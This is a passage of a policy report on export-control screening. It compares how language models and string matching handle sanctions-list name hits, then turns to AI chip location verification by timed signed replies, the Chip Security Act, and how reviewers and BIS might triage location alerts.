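A reviewer, whether a person or a language model, sees only the list entries that the search has paired with a customer. If the search does not return the right entry, the order goes ahead unless something else about it arouses suspicion. The recall of the whole process is therefore the search's recall multiplied by the share of returned true matches that the reviewer escalates.

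In Huyut's study, string matching missed 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, several times as many as any model cleared by mistake. All but two of the 83 had Turkish spellings of Arabic or Cyrillic names. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed 31 percent of the listed customers with Arabic names, because string matching never returned them for review.

The second search method, which compares numerical representations of names, found 22 more listed people but also produced 1,560 more hits. The fixed rule lost some of that gain because it also cleared any hit with a low string score, including Turkish spellings that only the second method had found. The models did not apply that test and missed fewer of the listed people.

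Using a language model to review hits could also justify a lower threshold in the first search. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) points out that false matches are little burden if no person has to read them. If the laboratory exporter lowered its threshold from 85 to 80, it would have 600 hits instead of 240, with 9 true matches instead of 8. A model that missed 2 percent of true matches would catch 8.8 of the 9 on average, slightly more than the 8 that perfect human reviewers would catch at the higher threshold. A model that missed as large a share as GPT-4o did at TikTok Pay would catch only 6.3, so the exporter can't tell whether the lower threshold helps without measuring the model's misses.

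Screening at any sensible threshold would miss most companies that a listed party owns under an unrelated name. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, studied 13,716 links between US federal contractors and their parent companies. In 3,222 of them, the two names shared no distinctive word, as with Blue Aerospace and its owner, Heico. Seven search methods, including ones that compared sounds, addresses and meanings, together returned only 6.8 percent of these links, so a reviewer would not have seen the other 93.2 percent.

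Gupta did not test language models as reviewers, but a better reviewer could not have helped with pairs that no search returned. The search would have to use ownership records to return the parent company as a candidate. The contractors in these pairs were ordinary companies that had reported their owners to the government. Companies that a listed party set up to avoid export controls would probably be harder to find.

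### Safeguards the results support

Huyut's study most clearly supports using a fixed rule to compare dates. The models classified 98.3 to 98.5 percent of the dates correctly, but a simple program can classify them all correctly if the policy defines a conflict precisely. The rule has to tolerate small errors and should treat a blank or placeholder date as unknown.

Identification numbers suit a fixed rule for the same reason. OpenSanctions Pairs includes a pair of men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed people. The older matching program scored them at 0.98 out of 1, but they have different national identity numbers and different fathers. For companies, the rule would compare registration numbers. It should clear a hit only if both numbers come from the same register, since one company can have numbers in several countries.

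Names need more judgment. Huyut proposed letting the model judge only the name, and clear a hit on that basis only if it is confident and the customer's name is not a near transliteration of the listed one. The study did not test this arrangement, but its error counts roughly indicate how much the first part could help. If the fixed rule had handled the dates, a second check had escalated every hit where the model's decision contradicted its own assessment, and the models' other judgments had stayed the same, DeepSeek's misses would have fallen from 21 to 3, Qwen's from 24 to 1 and Gemma's from 17 to 11. Gemma's remaining misses were all judgments about names, so doubtful names should still go to a person.

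Huyut also recommends that human reviewers sample the hits a model has cleared, because any listed parties it missed will be among them. A sample can reveal a pattern of bad reasoning, but it will rarely contain a listed party. If a model wrongly cleared 2 percent of true matches, the laboratory exporter, with 8 true matches per full screening, would have one such mistake in about six full screenings. The exporter could measure the miss rate much faster by planting disguised listed parties in the queue, as with human reviewers.

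### From bank customers to exporters' customers

Huyut's study relies heavily on birth dates, but an exporter's customers are mostly companies, which don't have them. List entries often lack company registration numbers too, so an exporter would have to rely more on the model's judgment of names and addresses, which a fixed rule cannot check. The TikTok Pay hits also involved individuals. Allen and Hatfield tested organization names, but not the Chinese, Russian and Arabic ones that cause exporters so much trouble. There seems to be no published test of a language model on an exporter's own hits.

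Comparing addresses may be the most promising use of language models for exporters. In Allen and Hatfield's test, the models outperformed string methods at rejecting lookalikes by a wider margin for addresses than for names. A model could plausibly match "Suite 3" with "Room 03" while keeping Office 305 separate from Office 306, which edit distance cannot do. An exporter could test this with BIS's four sample pairs and some neighboring offices.

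In all of these studies, the models judged whether two names, addresses or records matched. An unlisted company that shares an office with a listed one is a false match, and a model asked only about matches would correctly clear it. But the shared address would still be a red flag. The exporter should therefore instruct the model to check for red flags separately and escalate any that the evidence does not explain.

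The Ohio company's hit would be a good test of such instructions. Kestrel Bay Trading gave an address with no office number and did not name its owners. Under Huyut's policy, a model could not clear the hit because of those gaps, and BIS's advice on addresses has the same result. But a model might make the same kind of mistake as DeepSeek and treat "Marsa Building" and "Marsa Tower" as conflicting addresses, when BIS would probably consider the difference immaterial.

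## What an AI chip location alert shows

A buyer that passes every name, address and ownership check can still send the goods on to someone else. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, describes how this usually happens with AI chips. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

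Location checks test where a chip is after the sale and are meant to catch this kind of *diversion*, the movement of an exported item to an unauthorized user, use or place. A *location alert* is a notice that a chip appears to be outside its approved place, or that the check could not rule this out. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, suggested that regulators use location data to focus their investigations and find missing chips.

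### Timing a signed reply

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often can't get through a data center's walls and a smuggler can fake them. The main alternative is to time a message's round trip to the chip. A *landmark server*, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

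Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had on average t/2 milliseconds for each direction, so the distance d from the landmark to the chip has an upper limit:

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

A reply that takes 10 ms therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data center in Johor, at the southern end of Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. A chip that replies in 3 ms is within 300 km of that landmark. The island of Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China's territory that could plausibly house a data center, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. A reply from Hainan would take nearly 20 ms even over a perfectly straight cable.

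If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. It may still be in Johor, and congestion or slow signing by the chip may have delayed the reply. Internet providers also sometimes route domestic traffic through another country. If the Johor provider sent messages in both directions through Hong Kong, each would travel about 5,200 km, and a chip just across the strait from the landmark would take at least 52 ms to reply.

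A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is poor evidence that it is far away. The landmark can send fifty messages and use only the fastest reply, because slower replies do not weaken the limit that the fastest one sets on the chip's distance. Name matches lack this asymmetry because a reviewer can find evidence for or against a match.

The limit assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fiber. A microwave link carries signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, which would stretch the 10 ms limit to 1,500 km but make no difference to the 3 ms reply from Johor. A more serious weakness is that a smuggler could extract the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and load it onto a computer in Johor, which would then return fast and correctly signed replies.

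A system can also use measurements of the local network to convert delays into estimated distances. This gives a smaller area than the strict limit, but the estimate can be too high or too low and needs updating as the network changes. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, for a best accuracy of about 20 miles. Central Singapore is less than 15 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so a check might not show which country a chip is in.

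A location check also doesn't identify the user. A chip can stay in its approved data center while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet, and that rental may now require a separate license.

### Four kinds of alert

Different events can trigger an alert, and some say much more than others about where the chip is.

| Alert | Example | What it supports | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
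| Forbidden place | The chip replies to a landmark in Hong Kong in 2 ms | The chip is within about 200 km of Hong Kong | An error in the landmark's recorded location |
| No proof of an allowed place | The chip's fastest reply to Singapore takes 30 ms | The check did not rule out China | Congestion, an indirect route, slow signing |
| Missed check-in | The chip does not reply all week | The chip was off, disconnected or unable to reply | Repairs, storage, a firewall, a network failure |
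| Sign of tampering | The signature is invalid or the chip's software has changed | Something has altered the chip, its software or its messages | A failed update, an expired certificate, a hardware fault |

The first alert in the table is strong evidence because everywhere within 200 km of Hong Kong is Chinese territory or sea. A report based on the chip's internet address would be much weaker evidence, because a private network can make a chip in Johor appear to be in Shenzhen, or the reverse.

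Smugglers have little reason to let a chip produce such strong evidence, since they can disconnect it from the internet and still use it on an internal network. A diverted chip is therefore more likely to miss its check-ins, but so is a chip that is in a repair shop.

Suppose an exporter has 10,000 chips abroad, 20 of which have been diverted and disconnected. In one week, 1 percent of the others, about 100 chips, also miss their check-in for ordinary reasons. Only 20 of the 120 offline chips, or 17 percent, are then diverted ones. If 70 of the 100 come back online within a month, 20 diverted chips and 30 that are broken or in storage remain offline, and the diverted share rises to 40 percent. Waiting longer may not help, because a chip in storage can stay offline as long as a diverted one.

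Missed check-ins also come in batches. If a data center with 4,000 chips loses its connection, the system may issue 4,000 alerts for one event, much as a single customer can produce many hits in name screening. A count of alerts could therefore greatly overstate the number of incidents.

Slow replies are just as ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that companies should have to alert the authorities if the area where a chip could be is too large or may include an adversary's territory, because this would indicate suspicious behavior. An operator might delay replies to hide a chip's location, but the landmark can't distinguish a deliberate delay from a bad connection. The rule would therefore also produce alerts about honest operators in places with poor networks.

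Tampering can be good evidence of an attempt to evade the check, especially if an investigator finds that someone has opened the chip's casing or replaced its software, but it doesn't show where the chip is. An operator may have disabled the software because it distrusts the manufacturer and still kept every chip in the approved building.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The most recent detailed version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. It covers advanced chips and computers for data centers. Within a year of enactment, each exported chip or computer would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably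 verify whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the department adds.

The amendment permits several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the department considers reliable
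- timed messages, or "pings", from a trusted landmark server to secure software or firmware
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern

A US company that relies on attestations must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The amendment does not direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware, or features such as a kill switch that could stop a chip from working.

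The Chip Security Act might not produce any ping alerts for some exporters. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that inspections are only one of about four options and that the bill calls for them to be "periodic" instead of random. An operator that knows the date can prepare, so Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. The objection is reasonable because a company with missing chips could borrow others for the day, although an inspector who checked each chip's signature would notice the substitution.

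### What would trigger a report to BIS

The reporting duty has changed a great deal since Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025.

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting mandatory? | Yes, the department must require it | The department's final rule "may include" a reporting requirement |
| Who reports | Anyone with a license or other authorization to export or transfer the chip | Not specified; the department would seek public comments on whom to cover |
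| Trigger | "Credible information" of a wrong location, a wrong user, or actual or attempted tampering | The mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, including where there is evidence of tampering |
| Timing | Promptly | After a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism |

Under the 2025 draft, exporters had to report only if they had some evidence of a problem, but the 2026 amendment could require a report when they simply can't confirm that all is well. If a chip in Johor sent no signal for a month, its exporter would probably have had nothing to report under the 2025 draft, because a missing signal alone is hardly credible information that the chip has moved. Under a rule based on the 2026 amendment, the exporter could have to report the missing signal once the time for repairs had run out.

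The newer wording is also narrower. If the Johor chip turned up in Bangkok, the 2025 draft would have required a report, because Bangkok was not the location in the license application. The 2026 trigger would not apply unless the department had made Thailand a destination of concern. Timed replies suit the 2026 trigger better because they are accurate to 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to confirm that a chip is in a particular building but often enough to show that it isn't in China.

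A smuggler could avoid the 2025 trigger by disconnecting the chips and leaving no credible information behind. The 2026 trigger would catch that, but it would also produce reports about many chips that had never moved. Exporters face a similar choice when two addresses resemble each other, and BIS advises them to assume a match if they can't confidently rule one out. Even without a reporting rule, an exporter that ignored an alert could have trouble denying knowledge of a later violation, because the export regulations define knowledge broadly.

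The strength of the evidence from a failure to confirm chips' location also depends on the mechanism. If an auditor counts 3,900 chips at a site instead of 4,000 and gets no explanation for the difference, that is much stronger evidence of diversion than 100 missed pings.

### The Act's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, according to Rehman. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

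On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott publicly backed the measures for the first time, according to Politico's reporting in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval the lawmakers needed to attach them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

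As of December 4, the Act was not yet law and the final text had not appeared, though Bloomberg reported that it could come out that week. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's amendment on who must report and when. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that exporters may still have alternatives to pings.

### Is it feasible?

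When the sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology already existed. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association joined other trade groups in asking Congress to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. In March 2026, the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

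Nvidia belongs to that association but took a different position in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The Center for AI Safety, which argues for location verification, quotes Nvidia as calling a software-based version "technically feasible to develop". That is a weaker statement than the one Foster reported, since a product can be feasible to develop without being ready to use.

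The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Researchers have demonstrated timed, signed replies on Nvidia's H100 chips using Google cloud servers, so the basic method works. Transformer reports that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. None of this shows how reliably the system would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to defeat it.

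CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) takes a position between the two. It concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It prefers a central ping system to video inspections, inventory tools and other ways of locating chips, but only if physical inspections follow up the leads. It also finds significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention. Even a study that prefers pings to other remote methods expects them to produce leads that need physical inspection, so BIS should not treat an alert as proof of diversion.

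### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia said its new measures were meant to strengthen oversight of how customers worldwide deploy and access its technology. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

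The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Location monitoring was previously optional, so a smuggler could decline it. Nvidia now requires it for foreign neoclouds, but the requirement might not cover a front company that posed as another kind of business, as Janford Realtor allegedly did.

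In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

There seem to be no published error rates for Fleet Intelligence or any other location check on AI chips, and no published results from a field trial. The H100 demonstration showed that the method can work, and the 20-mile figure is its best-case accuracy, but neither shows what share of correctly located chips would fail a check. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 100 false alerts per round of checks, and a rate of 2 percent about 2,000. There is also no published figure for how many diverted chips the software would catch.

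## Which screening practices suit location alerts

If a round of location checks produced 2,000 false alerts, someone would have to decide which ones to pursue. Published proposals mostly cover the order of the verification steps. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests timed messages as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when they reveal an anomaly. CSET's plan follows the same order. There seems to be no published procedure for when a reviewer may close an alert without an inspection. Exporters and banks have made similar decisions about name hits for years, but the idea that their practices would suit chip location alerts is an inference from the screening record.

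### How a location alert differs from a name hit

When a customer's name matches a restricted-party list, the exporter can hold the shipment until a reviewer is satisfied. A location alert comes after the chips are delivered, when the exporter can only withhold later shipments, repairs or support. A slow review at that stage harms an honest customer less than it would before a sale, because the customer's chips keep running, but it gives a smuggler time to move more chips.

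Repeating a location check produces a new measurement, while repeating a name search returns the same score. Suppose smugglers have diverted 20 chips from a fleet of 100,000, and those chips stay online and fail every check. Another 100 chips are in the right place but also fail every check because they always reply over an indirect route. Each of the remaining chips has a 2 percent chance of failing a check because of a temporary delay.

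| | Alerts after one check | Chips that fail three checks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 20 | 20 |
| Honest chips on a permanently slow route | 100 | 100 |
| Honest chips with a passing delay | 1,998 | About 1 |
| Share that are diverted | 0.9% | 17% |

Two more checks remove nearly all the false alerts caused by passing delays, at almost no cost and without missing a diverted chip. They don't remove the false alerts caused by the slow routes. The calculation assumes that one delay doesn't make the next more likely. Congestion can last for hours, so the checks should be days apart.

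Reviewers of name hits spend most of their time working out whether two records describe the same party. With location alerts, there is usually little doubt about which chip is replying, because a chip can carry a unique key. The dispute is about where the chip is or who has it. The key is imperfect evidence, though. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by the location-technology vendor GeoComply and an advocacy group, describes the key as impossible to extract, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might manage it. They propose recognizing each chip by slight differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests.

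An inspector can also examine a chip in person, which gives better evidence than the documents that usually settle a name hit. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that fewer than a third of the cases the State Department closed in fiscal 2025 under Blue Lantern, its program for checking buyers of US defense goods, were unfavorable. That is only an upper limit, but a share of 1 or 2 percent would probably not be described as "fewer than a third." Such checks therefore probably find problems much more often than name hits do, although an unfavorable result doesn't necessarily mean that goods were diverted.

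### Evidence for clearing an alert

Reviewers should clear a location alert only on evidence that the data center's operator does not control. The operator usually knows best why a chip has stopped responding, so reviewers would be tempted to accept its explanation, as Banco do Brasil's New York branch did when it cleared an importer based on the importer's own statements.

| Operator's explanation | Evidence the operator controls | Independent evidence |
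|---|---|---|
| Traffic takes an indirect route | Its own network logs | A fast reply from the same chip to a landmark on another network |
| The chip is in storage | An inventory or photographs | A fast signed reply once the chip is on, or an inspector's count |
| The chip has gone for repair | A repair ticket | The manufacturer's record of receiving that chip |
| A software update failed | The server's error messages | A fast, valid reply after the operator reinstalls the software |

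Exporters' practice of writing down why they cleared a match also suits location alerts, with one change. A single note may have to cover thousands of chips, so it should list each chip it clears. If a data center with 4,000 chips loses its connection and 3,990 of them respond when it returns, the note should list those 3,990 and leave the other ten alerts open. A network outage would explain nearly all the alerts, but it would also be a good time for someone to remove a few chips.

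A second reviewer would be more useful here than in many screening offices, where senior staff see only the hits that junior staff escalate. A program can close any alert that a fast signed reply resolves, so two people could review all the remaining clearances. In the example, they would review at most 121 chips instead of 2,118, and probably far fewer sites. The second reviewer should see the measurements before the first reviewer's conclusion, to avoid the copying that misled PayPal's staff.

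### Unresolved alerts and old clearances

BIS already rates inconclusive inspections "unverified", for example when the buyer won't cooperate or the officer can't find the buyer. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), this rating, like an unfavorable one, requires follow-up. BIS may refer the case to its investigators or put the buyer on a watch list so that its future license applications get a closer look.

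A similar default would suit location alerts. If nobody has explained an alert by a set deadline, it should go to an inspector, and then to BIS if the inspection doesn't settle it. Meanwhile, the exporter would hold new shipments to the site. BIS assumes the worst by default when addresses nearly match, which would be too harsh as a first step here. In the example, it would wrongly treat about five chips as diverted for every one that was, when an inspection could tell them apart.

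Some honest sites would reach any deadline without sending a signal. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that many data centers have intermittent internet access or deliberately none, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing signal from such a site is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. The exporter and operator should agree on inspections or inventories before delivery. The amendment Huizenga proposed in June would allow these methods if the Commerce Department accepted them for that site.

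Clearances have to expire much sooner for chips than for names. Two separate companies usually stay separate for months, but an operator can move a chip the day after a check. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used banned chips from data centers in other countries. Server equipment developers had reportedly inspected the installed chips before someone dismantled them and shipped them to China. A clearance should therefore cover only the date of the evidence, and the next scheduled check should not rely on it.

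This leaves the 100 chips on slow routes, which would raise the same alert every time. It would be dangerous to put them on a false-hit list, as a name-screening team would. Suppose the system accepted a delay of 52 ms from one data center in Johor because its traffic went through Hong Kong. A smuggler could move those chips to Shenzhen and add enough delay that their replies still took 52 ms. A landmark on a better route would remove the false alerts without giving smugglers this opportunity. Where that isn't possible, the site needs periodic inspections.

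### Planted tests and audits

A company can test its screening system by planting altered names, which costs almost nothing. Testing a location check requires real chips, but the tester knows where they are. An independent team could place 60 chips in different data centers, move some abroad, disconnect others and delay the replies of the rest. It would count how many chips produced an alert and how many of those alerts reviewers wrongly cleared. Alerts on chips that stayed put would give the false-alert rate. As Teledyne FLIR found, a vendor's assurance that it is working on a problem does not replace such a test.

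The results would be rough at first. Even if the system caught all 60 chips that should have raised an alert, it could still be missing up to about 5 percent of such chips. But rough figures would be an advance, since nobody seems to have published any. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use their preferred methods, then decide what to require after a testing period. The testing period would be a good time to collect these figures.

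Audits of cleared cases should work better for chips than for names, because the auditor can visit the site instead of rereading the file. They would still need a fairly large sample. If reviewers cleared 1,000 alerts and were wrong about 10, a random sample of 50 would have only a 40 percent chance of including a mistake. Auditors could improve the odds by focusing on alerts that were cleared because of an explanation. They should also visit a few sites that have never triggered an alert, since a smuggler who copied a chip's key could make the chip appear to be where it should be. Rehman's argument for short-notice inspections applies to both kinds of visit.

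### Better identifiers at the source

More detailed list entries help exporters clear name hits without asking the customer. For chips, the equivalent would be an up-to-date record of each chip's key, approved site and current holder. That record is hard to keep because chips change hands. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report. Feldgoise said a chip may pass from its designer through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user. If nobody records the last sale, a reviewer may send questions about a chip that has stopped responding to a company that no longer owns it.

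CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and verifying that it is there, however often the chip is sold. Huizenga's amendment would make such a record optional, but Rehman thinks it should be mandatory.

Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist earlier proposed requiring companies to notify BIS when restricted AI chips change owner or location abroad. They particularly recommended this for transactions involving more than 100 items, with notice due within one month of the transaction's start, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. The threshold would spare small sellers some paperwork, but a smuggler could avoid it by buying 90 chips at a time, so location checks would need a record that covers every chip.

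### Who should decide

Exporters clear their own name hits and could clear their own location alerts too. The Center for AI Safety has presented this as a protection against government surveillance. As the center describes the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The exporter also knows the customer and the equipment better than an official would.

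The drawback is that the exporter would be judging a customer that may be about to place a larger order. If it wrongly clears a name hit and ships, it can be liable even if it acted in good faith. Its responsibility is less clear when a customer secretly moves a chip a year later, so it has less reason to investigate a location alert thoroughly.

Some of the people involved in a diversion scheme may work for the exporter. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* describes a March 2026 indictment charging three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of them was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. If the allegations are true, letting the seller close its own alerts would have given a participant in the scheme a chance to influence how they were resolved.

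CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar lists BIS, the exporter and an accredited outside auditor as possible inspectors, but notes that no accreditation system for auditors exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the exporter would also have a conflict of interest, which BIS could reduce by assigning auditors to sites.

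The best arrangement is probably for the exporter to supply sales records and help the operator explain an alert, and for the third party to decide whether to close it. BIS would handle the alerts that the third party did not close and audit a sample of those it did. Until accredited third parties exist, exporters will have to do the first review, preferably with staff who don't report to the sales department. Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS check exporters' past customer reviews where necessary, and that Congress reward whistleblowers. Both ideas would help here, the second because the only person who knows that an alert is real may be a salesperson.

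Industry groups object to the work involved as well as the technology. The trade groups that wrote to Congress in July 2025 called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome", according to Transformer, and warned that they might cost too much without achieving their goals. CSIS expects companies to need audits, plans for responding to incidents, and coordination among their lawyers, engineers and salespeople. The objection is strongest for alerts that software could have closed, and weaker for a missing server that the seller would have to ask about anyway, since exporters are not allowed to ignore signs of diversion.

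### BIS's capacity to inspect

BIS could not inspect every site if there were a large number of alerts. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on buyers, in 73 countries and for every kind of controlled item, and 1,786 of them took place after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the checks. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* counts 25 of these officers, or roughly 65 checks each if there were as many in 2025. A single round of 2,000 false alerts would require more checks than BIS completed that year if every chip were at a different site.

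The investigators who would receive the results are also busy. BIS (2025) told Congress that its enforcement agents were each handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. BIS was asking for funding at the time, so it had reason to stress the workload.

The inspector general's audit is better evidence, and more worrying, because it found that BIS had trouble finishing the few checks it selected. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, about 7 in every 100,000. The auditors found 99 of these checks still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth $1.75 million.

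The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines, which give staff 10 days to submit a favorable result to a supervisor and 5 days to submit any other result. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its watch list as its rules required, and in five it had not opened a preliminary investigation. BIS's case-tracking system could not notify anyone that a check was overdue, and BIS management learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

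The Chip Security Act would add few staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) allows for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees under the March 2026 committee version, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That version, as Rehman quotes it, made reports of failed checks mandatory. The employees would write regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate does not mention investigating location alerts.

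BIS has also requested more staff in its fiscal 2027 budget, including 290 more enforcement agents, 57 positions to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. At the same rate of work, 65 officers could do about 4,200 checks a year. Avellar doubts that even the full $450 million request would close the gap. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

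BIS should receive few alerts, each with the evidence attached. CSET's cost comparison also supports using inspections sparingly. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did.

### Three invented alerts

A procedure built from these practices could have five steps. The 30-day deadline is arbitrary, and a trial might show that another works better.

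1. The third party repeats the check over several days, using more than one landmark. A fast enough signed reply closes the alert.
2. A reviewer groups the remaining alerts by site and asks the operator to explain them. The exporter holds new shipments to the site.
3. If independent evidence supports the explanation, the reviewer writes down the grounds, and a second reviewer must agree before the alert closes.
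4. After 30 days, an inspector visits the site without warning.
5. The third party reports to BIS whatever the inspection does not settle. It reports strong evidence that a chip is in a forbidden place at once.

In the first case, 64 chips in Johor start taking 30 ms to answer the Singapore landmark, which is too slow to rule out that they are in China. The next two checks give the same result. The operator blames a damaged cable. Its network logs are consistent with that, but the operator could have altered them. The third party then tries a landmark in Kuala Lumpur that uses a different network. All 64 chips answer in 4 ms, which places them within 400 km of that city and far from China. The alert closes at the first step, and nobody has to decide whether the cable was damaged. The third party adds the Kuala Lumpur landmark to the site's regular checks.

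**Missing servers near Bangkok.** Two servers with 16 chips stop responding. The operator says their power supplies have failed and sends photographs of the servers in a storeroom. The photographs may be old, and the manufacturer has no record of a repair request. A video tour would be cheaper than a visit, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage one or generate it with AI. After 30 days, an inspector arrives unannounced with a spare power supply. If all 16 chips give signed replies on the spot, the reviewers can clear the alert as of that day. If only 12 are there, the third party reports the missing four to BIS and includes the operator's photographs.

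Suppose a new company in Penang buys 256 chips, and all of them stop responding on the same night. A week later, two of them reply to the Hong Kong landmark in 2 ms with valid signatures. The main innocent explanation is that the landmark's recorded location is wrong. The third party can test this by exchanging timed messages with other landmarks, a method GeoComply describes. If the location is right, at least two of the chips are in or near Hong Kong. The third party reports all 256 chips to BIS that day without asking the buyer for an explanation, because asking would only warn the buyer. The exporter stops the buyer's other orders and looks for customers with the same owners or address.

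The report would not show who moved the chips, and the buyer in Penang might have sold them in good faith, so BIS would have to investigate. Evidence this clear will be rare, so most useful reports would probably come from cases like the one near Bangkok.

### Three readings of the screening record

Enforced deadlines may matter as much as fewer alerts, because reviews can be neglected even when there are few of them. BIS neglected inspections in China and Hong Kong although it had selected fewer than 130 a year there. The auditors blamed weak oversight, and a supervisor partly blamed the lack of automatic reminders. The PayPal and Banco do Brasil cases illustrate how review in name screening can become a formality, but they don't prove that large numbers of false alerts were the cause.

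The safeguards that keep reviewers from accepting a customer's story or forgetting to follow up on a name match also apply to location alerts, because reviewers can make the same mistakes there. The two tasks still differ in important ways. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means something only in context. A chip in Singapore might serve a US company or an intermediary with ties to China, and finding out which would take a great deal of infrastructure and international cooperation. CSIS adds that technical signals can't replace an enforcement agency. Both points are sound, and because of these differences, figures from name screening can't be used to predict how many location alerts will be false, even though 99 percent of name hits may be.

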